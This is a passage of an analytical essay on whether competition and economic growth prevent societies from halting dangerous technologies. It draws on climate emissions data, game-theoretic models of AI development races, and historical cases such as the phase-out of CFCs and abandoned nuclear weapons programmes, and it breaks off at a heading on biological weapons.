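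The fall in fossil emissions came mainly from the war in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised oil prices. Emissions from oil fell by 1.9%, while those from coal rose by 0.6%. Glen Peters, who worked on the estimates, said in Boston 25 News' *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran war* (2026) that a lasting shift away from oil would look like a slow peak and decline, whereas oil emissions had been rising and then dropped suddenly. Global emissions had fallen only twice earlier this century, in the recession of 2009 and the pandemic of 2020. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) puts those falls at 1.5% and 5.7%. Emissions rebounded both times, and the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré expects another rebound when the oil crisis ends, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

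Governments have pledged much smaller emissions cuts than the Paris Agreement's goals require. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) describes the latest Emissions Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which measures this shortfall. Global greenhouse gas emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, too close to the 2024 figure to tell whether they are falling. UNEP has concluded that the world can no longer avoid warming of more than 1.6°C. To exceed 1.5°C by as little as possible and return to it by 2100, emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Fully carrying out countries' latest pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%. Current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, and the pledges to 2.6°C.

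The gap between pledges and policies narrowed mainly because the United States left the Paris Agreement, so UNEP stopped counting its pledge. A government can recognise a danger, promise to act on it, and withdraw the promise when a new president takes office, even if the evidence has not changed.

Substitutes for fossil fuels have been spreading quickly. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are far cheaper than they were in 2010. Renewable sources generated 33.8% of the world's electricity in 2025, more than coal for the first time, according to UNEP figures reported in Yeniçağ's *BM 2026 İklim Raporu* (2026). Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* that emissions from electricity generation fell by 0.9% that year, although total emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose by 0.7%. GreenTech Lead's *Global CO2 Emissions Reach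 38.4 bn Tonnes in 2025* reports that clean technologies installed since 2019, including electric vehicles and heat pumps, now displace about 7% of the world's fossil fuel use.

### Whether growing economies can cut emissions fast enough

A country *decouples* when its economy grows while its emissions fall. CSIRO counts 40 countries that decoupled significantly between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. They produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. National figures normally count only emissions produced inside the border, so a country can lower its reported emissions by importing steel it used to make. Even so, many countries have now combined growth with lower emissions, which shows that it is possible.

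Critics of growth mostly argue that countries are decoupling emissions from economic growth too slowly. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel argued in 2023 that the rich countries that had decoupled were not cutting emissions nearly fast enough to meet the Paris targets. Opponents of this view can reply that past rates are a poor guide to future ones because clean technology is getting cheaper and spreading faster.

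A rough calculation shows how much growth matters to this dispute. Emissions equal the size of the economy multiplied by emissions per dollar of output. UNEP's path requires emissions to fall by about 6% a year until 2035, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The required fall in emissions per dollar then depends on how fast the world economy grows:

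| Growth of the world economy per year | Required yearly fall in emissions per dollar |
|---|---|
| 3% | 8.7% |
| 0% | 6.0% |
| −4% | 2.1% |

Gulf News reports that fossil emissions rose by an average of 0.9% a year over the past decade. If the economy grew by about 3% a year, emissions per dollar fell by about 2% a year. To meet the target, emissions per dollar would have to fall more than four times as fast with continued growth, and three times as fast even without it. Growth does make the target harder to reach, as its critics say, but most of the work is replacing existing plants, cars and boilers, which would be necessary even if the economy stopped growing. If emissions per dollar keep falling at the present rate, the world economy would have to shrink by about 4% a year to meet the target, and would be a third smaller after ten years.

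How fast emissions must fall also depends on the target. If they fell in a straight line to zero, they would total half of what the present rate would produce over the same period. Based on CSIRO's figures for the remaining carbon budgets, emissions would then have to reach zero in about 7 years to keep warming to 1.5°C, 24 years for 1.7°C and 48 years for 2°C. Decoupling is far too slow to meet the 1.5°C target. Decoupling fast enough for 2°C looks achievable, but governments agreed to a stricter goal.

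The defenders' best evidence is that global emissions may be close to their peak. CSIRO reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes more emissions in 2026 than in 2025, offsetting two-thirds of the increase that rising demand would otherwise cause. On those figures, these technologies would need to expand only one and a half times as fast to offset the whole increase. Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute told Boston 25 News that emissions may already be at or near their peak, because the switch to electric cars and trucks is permanent. But Malte Meinshausen, a climate scientist at the University of Melbourne, expects oil producers outside the Gulf to use their windfall from the war to look for more oil.

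Growth also makes it easier to start building substitutes for existing power plants, though it doesn't close the old ones. A new wind farm can supply new demand in a growing economy, but in an economy of fixed size it can only displace an existing plant, whose owner will fight it.

### Proposals to stop growing

Advocates of degrowth want rich societies to produce and consume less, and to share what they have more equally. The ecologist Pueyo writes in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) that these advocates agree that indefinite growth in the use of energy and materials is impossible, and that growth in GDP is not always desirable. Pueyo accepts that GDP might keep rising without greater use of resources, for instance through online services.

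One proposal he considers worth trying is Christian Felber's "common good balance sheet". Firms would report on their social and environmental performance, using measures that citizens had helped design, and independent auditors would ideally check the results. Customers and public agencies could then favour firms that did well. Firms would still compete, but those that paid good wages and used few resources would gain business and tend to expand, while those that cut costs by harming others would lose business.

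In *Melancholy Hues*, Naudé (2023) rejects both degrowth and green growth, which is the attempt to keep the economy growing without further damage to the environment. Naudé thinks degrowth would be a costly way to cut emissions, would amount to austerity for the working class, and has no chance politically. The last objection seems the strongest, because a plan to shrink the economy requires governments to make, all at once, the open decisions about taxes, pensions and working hours that they already avoid.

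Naudé doubts that green growth can succeed because an economy may never be able to grow without using more materials. That may be true, but it matters less for fossil fuels. An economy can stop burning coal, oil and gas without reducing its total use of materials, which makes this a narrower and easier goal. Naudé instead recommends accepting that societal collapse is inevitable and managing it to limit the harm. The difficulty of two policies is weak evidence that collapse is inevitable, and people who believed it was would have little reason to try either policy.

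### Pueyo on growth and artificial intelligence

Pueyo is mainly concerned that a growth-driven economy might select for dangerous AI even if nobody wanted it. He supposes that engineers can make superintelligent machines pursue whatever goals their owners give them, and asks what happens when such machines run firms in a market with almost no political limits.

His argument starts from a claim that several schools of economists share, that firms tend to maximise their growth. Their managers need not intend this, because firms that grow faster come to dominate, much as in natural selection. A firm's growth depends heavily on the earnings it keeps:

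retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners and lenders − depreciation − taxes

Competition then favours firms that pay less to workers, managers and owners. Wages fall to whatever keeps people alive and working, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Machines replace senior managers. Payments to owners disappear because firms that keep all their earnings outgrow those that pay some out. Eventually firms produce mainly what other firms need for investment, and the economy may grow enormously without benefiting any human being.

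Arithmetic supports the step about owners. If two firms both earn 8% a year on their capital, and one reinvests everything while the other pays out half, the first grows 47-fold in fifty years and the second sevenfold. Pueyo draws some hope from the argument, because rich people who expect machines to replace them too have a reason to support change.

Pueyo's scenario is weak because it assumes that politics does almost nothing. Shareholders appoint directors and can dismiss them, and a firm that never paid anyone would survive only if the law let it operate without effective owners. Pueyo replies that people who only drew profits from such firms would be like parasites on a more intelligent host, which would be unstable in a competitive system. But pensioners and children already live on what others produce, and laws and customs have kept this stable for a long time. The scenario is a good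 warning against letting automated firms escape the law, and Pueyo presents it as a thought experiment with vast uncertainty rather than a forecast.

Competition selects for dangerous technology only when the rules let firms avoid paying for the harm they cause. Asbestos was profitable for decades because workers and their families bore most of the harm. If manufacturers had had to pay for each death, competition would have favoured the firms that switched to another material first. Liability wouldn't deter a firm from risking an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to collect damages. A government would have to restrain the firm beforehand, through licences, mandatory insurance or a ban.

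Degrowth would also not prevent some kinds of dangerous AI. The United States built the atomic bomb to win a war, and a government that didn't care about GDP might still want powerful AI for its army. Pueyo hopes that a change of values at every level would help with autonomous weapons too, but he gives no reason to think that rival states would change their values at the same time.

### What a substitute changes

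Emissions have begun to fall where good substitutes for fossil fuels exist, as in electricity generation. They have been harder to cut in steel, cement and long flights, where substitutes are expensive or scarce. This is consistent with growth being an obstacle to stopping a technology mainly when people would have to give up what it provides. When a substitute provides the same thing at a similar price, the economy can keep growing, and the losses fall mostly on the owners of old equipment and their workers.

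Even then, a society may not stop. According to Daily Sabah, US greenhouse gas emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, because electricity demand grew and coal power recovered. The United States could have met that demand with wind and solar power, but President Trump's administration had rolled back clean energy policies and promoted fossil fuels. The need for growth better explains the rise in India's fossil emissions, which the Global Carbon Project projects at 4.4% in 2026. Many Indians still use little energy, and demand can rise faster than clean supply even when clean power is cheap.

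AI's uses divide in a similar way. Rollo's *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, written for an organisation that campaigns against economic growth, points out that AI systems built for one task, such as reading medical scans or predicting the shapes of proteins, already bring large benefits. Rollo thinks companies want general systems largely because replacing human labour would be profitable. If so, a country could ban general systems and still get many of the scientific and medical benefits from narrow ones. But no narrow system can do every job in an office, and the broad competence and independence that would make an AI system valuable as a worker also make it dangerous. General systems have no obvious substitute for that use, so halting them would mean giving up the growth they would bring by replacing workers.

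## Competition between companies and between states

A company or government that refuses to slow a dangerous technology can usually point to a rival that would continue if it stopped. If the rival then pulls ahead, the one that stopped is worse off and the world is no safer. Some people conclude that competition makes restraint impossible for anyone who wants to survive. Others conclude that each side will stop only if it is confident the other will too, which is a much smaller obstacle.

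### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology follows its own path and societies mostly adapt to it. Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) is a classic version. He thought the technology of production develops in a roughly fixed order, so no society could reach the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before electricity. As evidence, he noted that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that most advances are small steps, and that scientists can often predict in general terms what will be possible decades ahead.

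Heilbroner explained this order by two constraints. Engineers can't build what nobody yet understands, and they can't build it economically until other industries can supply the parts. Hero of Alexandria made a steam device in ancient times, but it remained a toy because a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy. Heilbroner called his evidence only suggestive. He was also cautious about how far machines shape politics. He predicted that computers would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but would not say whether they would bring capitalists or commissars.

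Even if technologies have to be developed in a fixed order, that order doesn't force a society to keep developing them. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop such technology, so a determinist still has to explain why those societies can't stop wanting it.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an explanation he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies that adopt useful technologies become richer and better armed. Those that decline them lose trade, territory or independence, unless they copy the adopters in time. Economic and military competition therefore limits societies to a narrow range of paths, whatever people prefer. Japan fits the pattern well. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and within a few decades its government had imported railways, modern rifles and factory machinery.

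In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that leaders who face more competition from other states fear attack or coercion, and are therefore more willing to adopt policies that speed up their country's uptake of inventions, most of which come from abroad. But a country that adopts useful technologies faster under pressure can still refuse a few of them.

Dafoe thought that determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales. Competition may explain why every great power built railways, but not why France and Spain chose different track widths. His mechanism works only if the technology gives a real advantage that a society can't get in another way, and falling behind has serious consequences. A country that bans a pesticide may lose some farm exports, but it doesn't risk invasion. Even when these conditions hold, a society may go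 without a technology for a long time before it suffers.

Some AI developers make the determinist claim about their own work. Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy", holds that people discover technologies rather than choose them and that full automation is inevitable. In *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, Drago (2025) replies that this belief is closer to faith than to law and conveniently excuses those who speed up harmful technologies. Drago wants developers to build an AI equivalent of renewable energy, a powerful technology that keeps people in control. Drago also co-founded an AI company, so both sides have a commercial interest. But he is right that the belief is useful to Mechanize, and it can also help make itself true, because people who are sure that their rivals can't stop have little reason to stop.

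### Societies that took other paths

Premodern societies did not all end up with much the same technologies, which suggests that competition left more than one path open. Matthijs Maas, who writes about the history of technology and the future of AI, has collected examples. In *No True Scotland* he mentions Cahokia, a large and complex society in North America that had no writing, and Pacific navigators who memorised sea routes with stick charts. The cities of the Indus Valley had trade, monuments and a script, like other early civilisations, but their social structure was much more equal.

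Maas argues that a determinist who discounts these societies' choices because the societies were not truly technological would be committing something like the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone saves a generalisation by disowning every exception. If a civilisation is defined as a society that developed writing and metal tools, then it is true only by definition that all civilisations developed them. Maas also rejects the idea that premodern cases matter only insofar as they led to the industrial revolution. Historians still disagree about whether its main cause was coal, the printing press, a large population or something else, so nobody can say which earlier choices led towards it.

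Maas also makes a good point about survivorship bias. Historians tend to study the states that survived, and those states may look as if they survived because of their technology. He accepts that farming states usually outcompeted the herding peoples around them. But the Sea Peoples attacked and helped bring down Bronze Age states that had more elaborate technology than they did, and complicated supply chains left some states more exposed to ecological shocks. Peoples without a central bureaucracy also prospered next to empires for long periods. Records of such societies are poor. In the second century, for example, the Kushan built wooden towers more than 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning burned them down completely.

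These cases refute the claim that there is only one workable set of technologies. They are much weaker evidence against Dafoe's mechanism, which predicts variety wherever competition is weak. An ocean separated Cahokia from any state that could have conquered it with guns, whereas the United States and China watch each other constantly. Better counter-evidence would be a technology that strong states wanted and could have built, but gave up while their rivals were watching. Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that there are surprisingly many such cases, including technologies that many people at the time considered inevitable.

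### Two kinds of standoff

Whether rivals can stop depends partly on what each would do if it knew the other had stopped. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so two suspects who care only about their own sentences both confess. Each then serves five years, though each would have served one if both had stayed silent.

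In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, but a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who expects help should therefore hunt the stag, and one who doesn't should hunt a hare. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are *equilibria*, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing course alone.

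Promises do almost nothing to secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking its own. In a stag hunt, a credible promise can be enough, because each side wants to keep its promise if it expects the other to do the same.

The choice to burn fossil fuels often resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten similar countries each gain $30 from burning a tonne of coal, which does $100 of damage spread equally among them. A country that burns its tonne suffers only $10 of the damage it causes, so burning leaves it $20 better off whatever the others do. If all ten burn, each gains $30 and suffers $100 of damage, so each would be $70 better off if they all stopped. But a country that stopped alone would lose another $20. A country that suffered more than $30 of the damage from its own coal would have reason to stop by itself.

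### Carlsmith's race

People often describe the race to build advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, each country would prefer that both slow down, but each will rush anyway because it wants to win and trusts its own safety work more than the other's. Carlsmith thinks this description may make the situation look harder than it is. A country that rushes to build superintelligence on its own may be destroyed by it, whereas the winner of the coal contest in the last example survives and keeps its $20.

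In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if a country builds superintelligence before its rival does, and a 60% chance if the rival builds it first. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%. To find the best choice, we also need to know how much the country cares who leads the world afterwards. Suppose, purely for illustration, that extinction is worth 0, a world led by the country itself 1, a world led by its rival 0.5, and a shared order 0.75. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. Then

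both hold back: 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675

rush alone: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

both rush: ½ × (0.5 × 1) + ½ × (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35

hold back alone: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

A country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (0.675) than by rushing (0.5). If it expects its rival to rush, it does better by rushing (0.35) than by holding back (0.2). This is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual rushing are both stable. A race between two countries therefore does not prove that either prefers it to mutual restraint. Each may be rushing because it would do worse by holding back alone.

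Neither country needs to be certain of the other. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

0.675q + 0.2(1 − q) > 0.5q + 0.35(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 46%. Two governments that each thought the other slightly more likely than not to hold back would both do so, although they could reach the opposite result if each started with a little less trust. This is why Carlsmith worries about leaders who treat a rival's defection as obvious, since in a stag hunt that prediction can fulfil itself.

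Restraint stops being stable when a country dislikes its rival enough. Let v be the value of a world led by the rival, and suppose that a shared order is always worth the midpoint between v and 1. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, and rushing alone is still worth 0.5. Restraint is stable only if

0.9 × (1 + v)/2 > 0.5, or v > 0.11

When v is below 0.11, the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would rush even if it were certain that the other would hold back, although both would still prefer mutual restraint to a race. As v falls towards that point, each country needs to be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. At v = 0.25, it would have to be 76% sure.

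The calculation above assumes that only the winner's system matters. Suppose instead that when both countries rush, both systems get built, either can cause extinction, and their failures are independent. The chance of surviving is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If the world that follows is worth 0.75 on average, rushing against a rushing rival is worth 0.15, less than the 0.2 from holding back. Each country then does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but doesn't claim that the real incentives favour restraint this much.

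### When one side doesn't believe in the danger

Everything so far assumes that both countries believe the same figures. The next table keeps the illustrative values but changes how dangerous one country thinks the technology is. Compared with the risk if that country wins, the risk is still 1.2 times as high if its rival wins and a fifth as high if neither rushes.

| Believed risk if it builds first | Both hold back | Rush alone | Both rush | Hold back alone |
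|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A country that believes the risk is 50% is in the stag hunt described above. At 25%, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would rather both sides held back than both rushed, but would cheat on an agreement if it could. The switch from one game to the other comes at a believed risk of about 29%. A country that sees no danger rushes whatever its rival does, and gains nothing from an agreement even if both sides keep it. If it expects to win the race, it prefers racing to an agreement.

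One such country is enough to start a race. Its rival may believe in the full 50% risk, but must now choose between rushing, worth 0.35, and holding back alone, worth 0.2. Carlsmith considers this worse than either of the standard games, because the side that doesn't believe in the risk does not want to join a regime in which everyone slows down. A treaty would do little good until somebody had persuaded that side of the danger.

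The middle row of the table may be the most realistic one for AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have estimated the chance of a catastrophe from AI at between 10% and 25%. With these values, people who thought extinction was that likely would rush even if they were certain their rivals would wait. They would also welcome a rule that bound everybody, and holding both positions need not be hypocritical. But a small change in the values can reverse the result. For someone who believes the risk is 25%, raising the value of the shared order from 0.75 to 0.8 would make holding back the better choice.

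### How a race wears down safety

Rivals who don't stop can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, though the model also applies to other races where being first matters greatly. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

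A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the two-country example above, a rival-led world was worth 0.5, which corresponds to e = 0.5.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

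s = μ/(e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to be the one that suffers from its own carelessness by winning. More enmity also means less safety. A larger μ has the opposite effect, since cutting corners matters less when differences in skill are large.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the equilibrium when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2.

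| | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, because it can win only by cutting corners. When all the teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would allow twice as much safety. Carlsmith calls using up a lead on safety "burning" it, and notes that a company can do this without anyone else's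 agreement, but only while the lead lasts.

Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Knowing every team's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, it lowers the risk from 78% to 67%, though the risk is lower still, at 50%, when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own.

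The result does not show that secrecy is good policy. According to *AI race*, an online reference entry, wide awareness of it might encourage teams to be secretive, which would make it harder for them to trust one another, a problem Armstrong and colleagues also mention. Their model leaves out the main benefit of information, because its teams can choose how carefully to race but cannot agree to stop. In Carlsmith's example, a country that learns that its rival is holding back has a reason to hold back too. Ideally, rivals would know what the others are doing without knowing how capable they are, but inspectors who can establish what a rival is doing will often discover its capabilities as well.

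The advice on the number of teams and the enmity between them is sounder. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Mergers would reduce the number of racers, but a merged project would hold more power, which creates a different danger.

### Many actors who can each act alone

A dangerous technology can go ahead even if nobody is racing and nearly everyone thinks it should stop. Suppose that n laboratories could each make a vaccine-resistant virus for research, and that each decides independently, with probability p, that the benefits justify the risk. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

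1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of going ahead by mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Philosophers call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can act for all of them, the most optimistic member in effect decides, and in a large enough group that member is probably mistaken. The same calculation gives the chance that at least one of many malicious people causes a catastrophe, but the unilateralist's curse arises even when everyone means well and has thought carefully.

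A shared decision would reduce the risk far more than making each laboratory more cautious. If ten laboratories decide separately, each one's chance of proceeding must fall from 5% to about 1% to bring the chance that any of them proceeds down to 10%. If they agreed to go ahead only when at least six were in favour, the chance would be about three in a million, even with each laboratory still 5% likely to be in favour. These figures assume independent judgements. Laboratories that read the same evidence and talk to one another will make some of the same judgements, and if all ten always agreed, the chance that anyone proceeded would be 5% under either arrangement.

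Group decisions also have a drawback. If every laboratory had to consent to research, the most pessimistic one would decide whether it went ahead, and useful work would often stop for no good reason. That may be acceptable where a mistake could kill millions of people, but not in ordinary medicine.

### When assurance is enough

Rival companies in one country are much easier to stop than rival countries, because they already have a government above them. Carlsmith points out that a basic function of a state is to solve coordination problems that private actors won't solve themselves. A company that says competition leaves it no choice is therefore giving its government a reason to regulate the whole industry. Carlsmith would make it illegal for an AI company to take a serious risk with everyone's lives unless a neutral third party had certified its case for safety. He would expect that case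 to be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He is still fairly pessimistic about governments doing this, though less so than about an international agreement.

Foreign rivals can weaken a government's resolve to stop a technology, and there is no world government to make those rivals stop too. Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be wise, even if it made AI safer, because concentrating so much power has other dangers. Whether a country can stop without a world government depends on the technology.

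Sometimes a country can stop without any assurance that its rivals will do the same. A country that banned leaded petrol protected its own children whatever its neighbours did. The United States gave up biological weapons partly because developing them first would have made them easier for its enemies to copy. Competition is no obstacle in such cases, and a government that gives its rivals as the reason for continuing is probably mistaken or making excuses.

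When two rivals both believe that the technology could destroy them, and neither thinks the other's success would be nearly as bad, neither has much temptation to cheat. Each still needs good enough evidence that the other has stopped, and that assurance may be sufficient for both to hold back. This assurance is harder to get when there are more rivals. If ten rivals each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 35%. That is below the 46% that was enough in the two-country example, and a single rival that rushes ahead could be as dangerous as it was there.

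Competition defeats a halt when a country would gain by cheating even if everyone else kept the agreement, unless someone can penalize cheating enough to deter it. The country may gain because most of the harm falls on other people, as with coal, or because it hates its rival so much that winning matters almost as much as surviving. A capable rival that doesn't believe in the danger is harder to deal with, because it has no reason to sign. Penalties might still persuade it, but only if the country imposing them is strong enough to make them hurt.

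A government that says it continues with a dangerous technology only because it fears a rival should be able to describe the evidence that would persuade it to stop. The United States began its atomic bomb programme out of fear of Germany but continued it after Germany surrendered.

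## Dangerous technologies that were stopped or continued

A single lasting halt to a technology that people knew to be dangerous but still valued would refute the claim that stopping is impossible. The phase-out of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer is a good candidate. The hydrogen bomb is a clear case of the opposite outcome, since the United States built it against the advice of the government's own scientific advisers. It is much harder to say how common each outcome is, because nobody has a complete list of the technologies that governments and firms could have built but didn't.

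### Maas's survey of restraint

Matthijs Maas has come closest to compiling a full list of technologies that were delayed, forgone or abandoned. He says his list contains about 160 candidates, many of which need much more investigation. The selection he published on Verfassungsblog includes "death dust", a radioactive weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The physicist Edward Teller drew up plans for the 10-gigaton bomb, but nobody built it.

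In some entries nobody chose to forgo the technology, so they are not cases of restraint. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because they hadn't thought of it. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also says American electric cars declined after the 1900s because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to tour in them. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, thinks this effect is far too weak to explain the decline, and points out that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Early electric cars may simply have been worse than petrol cars.

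A researcher interviewed by Maastricht University (2019) listed coal, ozone-depleting aerosols and weather modification for war as technologies that societies have successfully abandoned. But the world's emissions from coal are still rising.

Maas reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they "undertook or considered", a count that includes programmes that never began. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, separates the stages. Thirty-one countries at least explored the possibility of a weapons programme, 17 launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. So 68% of the countries that explored the idea never got the bomb, compared with 41% of those that launched a programme. Of the 21 countries that never got the bomb, 14 stopped before launching a programme, when they had less to give up.

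Not every country that stopped its nuclear weapons programme did so freely. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, for example. Maas writes of "dozens" of voluntarily cancelled programmes, but by Bleek's figures fewer than two dozen countries could have cancelled one voluntarily, even counting South Africa, which built weapons and then gave them up.

Nuclear weapons spread much less than informed people expected. According to an article on the history website Bunk, the CIA judged after India's 1974 test that ten other nations had the potential and incentives to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989.

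### Resisted temptations

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. A government that gives up a weapon purely for its own safety would not qualify.

AI Impacts has investigated three cases of resisted technologies. The first is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. The second is nuclear power, which several countries have banned or made very expensive. The third is trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that going without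 such trials for COVID-19 vaccines led to between 100,000 and a million additional deaths.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives a good reason to doubt that these figures show strong restraint. A technology's benefits to the world are a temptation only to those who can capture them. Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier, and the health benefits of replacing coal with nuclear power are spread across millions of people rather than captured by power plant owners.

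According to the same analysis, officials can keep refusing a technology with large benefits because regulators are blamed for approving something harmful, but get little credit for approving something good and almost no blame for refusing it. Regulators therefore have both the authority and a motive to stop a technology, contrary to the idea that nobody in a modern society does. But the same motive also leads them to block useful technologies, and AI Impacts thinks public support for present nuclear safety rules is gravely mistaken. The three cases are therefore evidence that existing institutions can hold back something valuable for decades, but not that they choose the right things to hold back.

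*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by the researcher who did the case studies, draws a more optimistic conclusion from them. It argues that governments can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent its spread, because a country that copies an invention already has the designs and knows it works. Bleek's figures partly fit this argument. However, none of the three cases involved a known danger of catastrophe, and AI Impacts lists weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals only as plausible cases it hasn't investigated.

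### The ozone agreement

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who proposed putting lead in petrol, also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the late 1920s. They were safer than the poisonous and flammable gases in early refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans, foams and solvents.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Producers disputed this, but the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when other propellants and simple pumps could do the same job. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s,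 when further regulation seemed unlikely.

In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third each spring. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They signed before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the thinning. Confirmation came within months, and DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production completely, and they later brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Poorer countries had until 2010.

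The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controlling CFCs would cost tens of billions of dollars over many decades and bring trillions in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those estimates, the United States would have gained even by acting alone. American industry said that equipment worth more than $100 billion depended on CFCs, but owners could use most of it until it wore out. DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes, and once American producers faced regulation at home, they wanted their foreign competitors to face it too.

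The Montreal Protocol held partly because its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and because from 1990 the richer members paid the poorer ones' extra costs of complying. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although governments reported almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

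The main substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce those as well. CFCs are still a counterexample to the claim that modern societies cannot stop a technology they know to be catastrophic. Companies had invested heavily in a product that worked well, but governments accepted that it was dangerous and permanently ended almost all production.

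### Biological weapons

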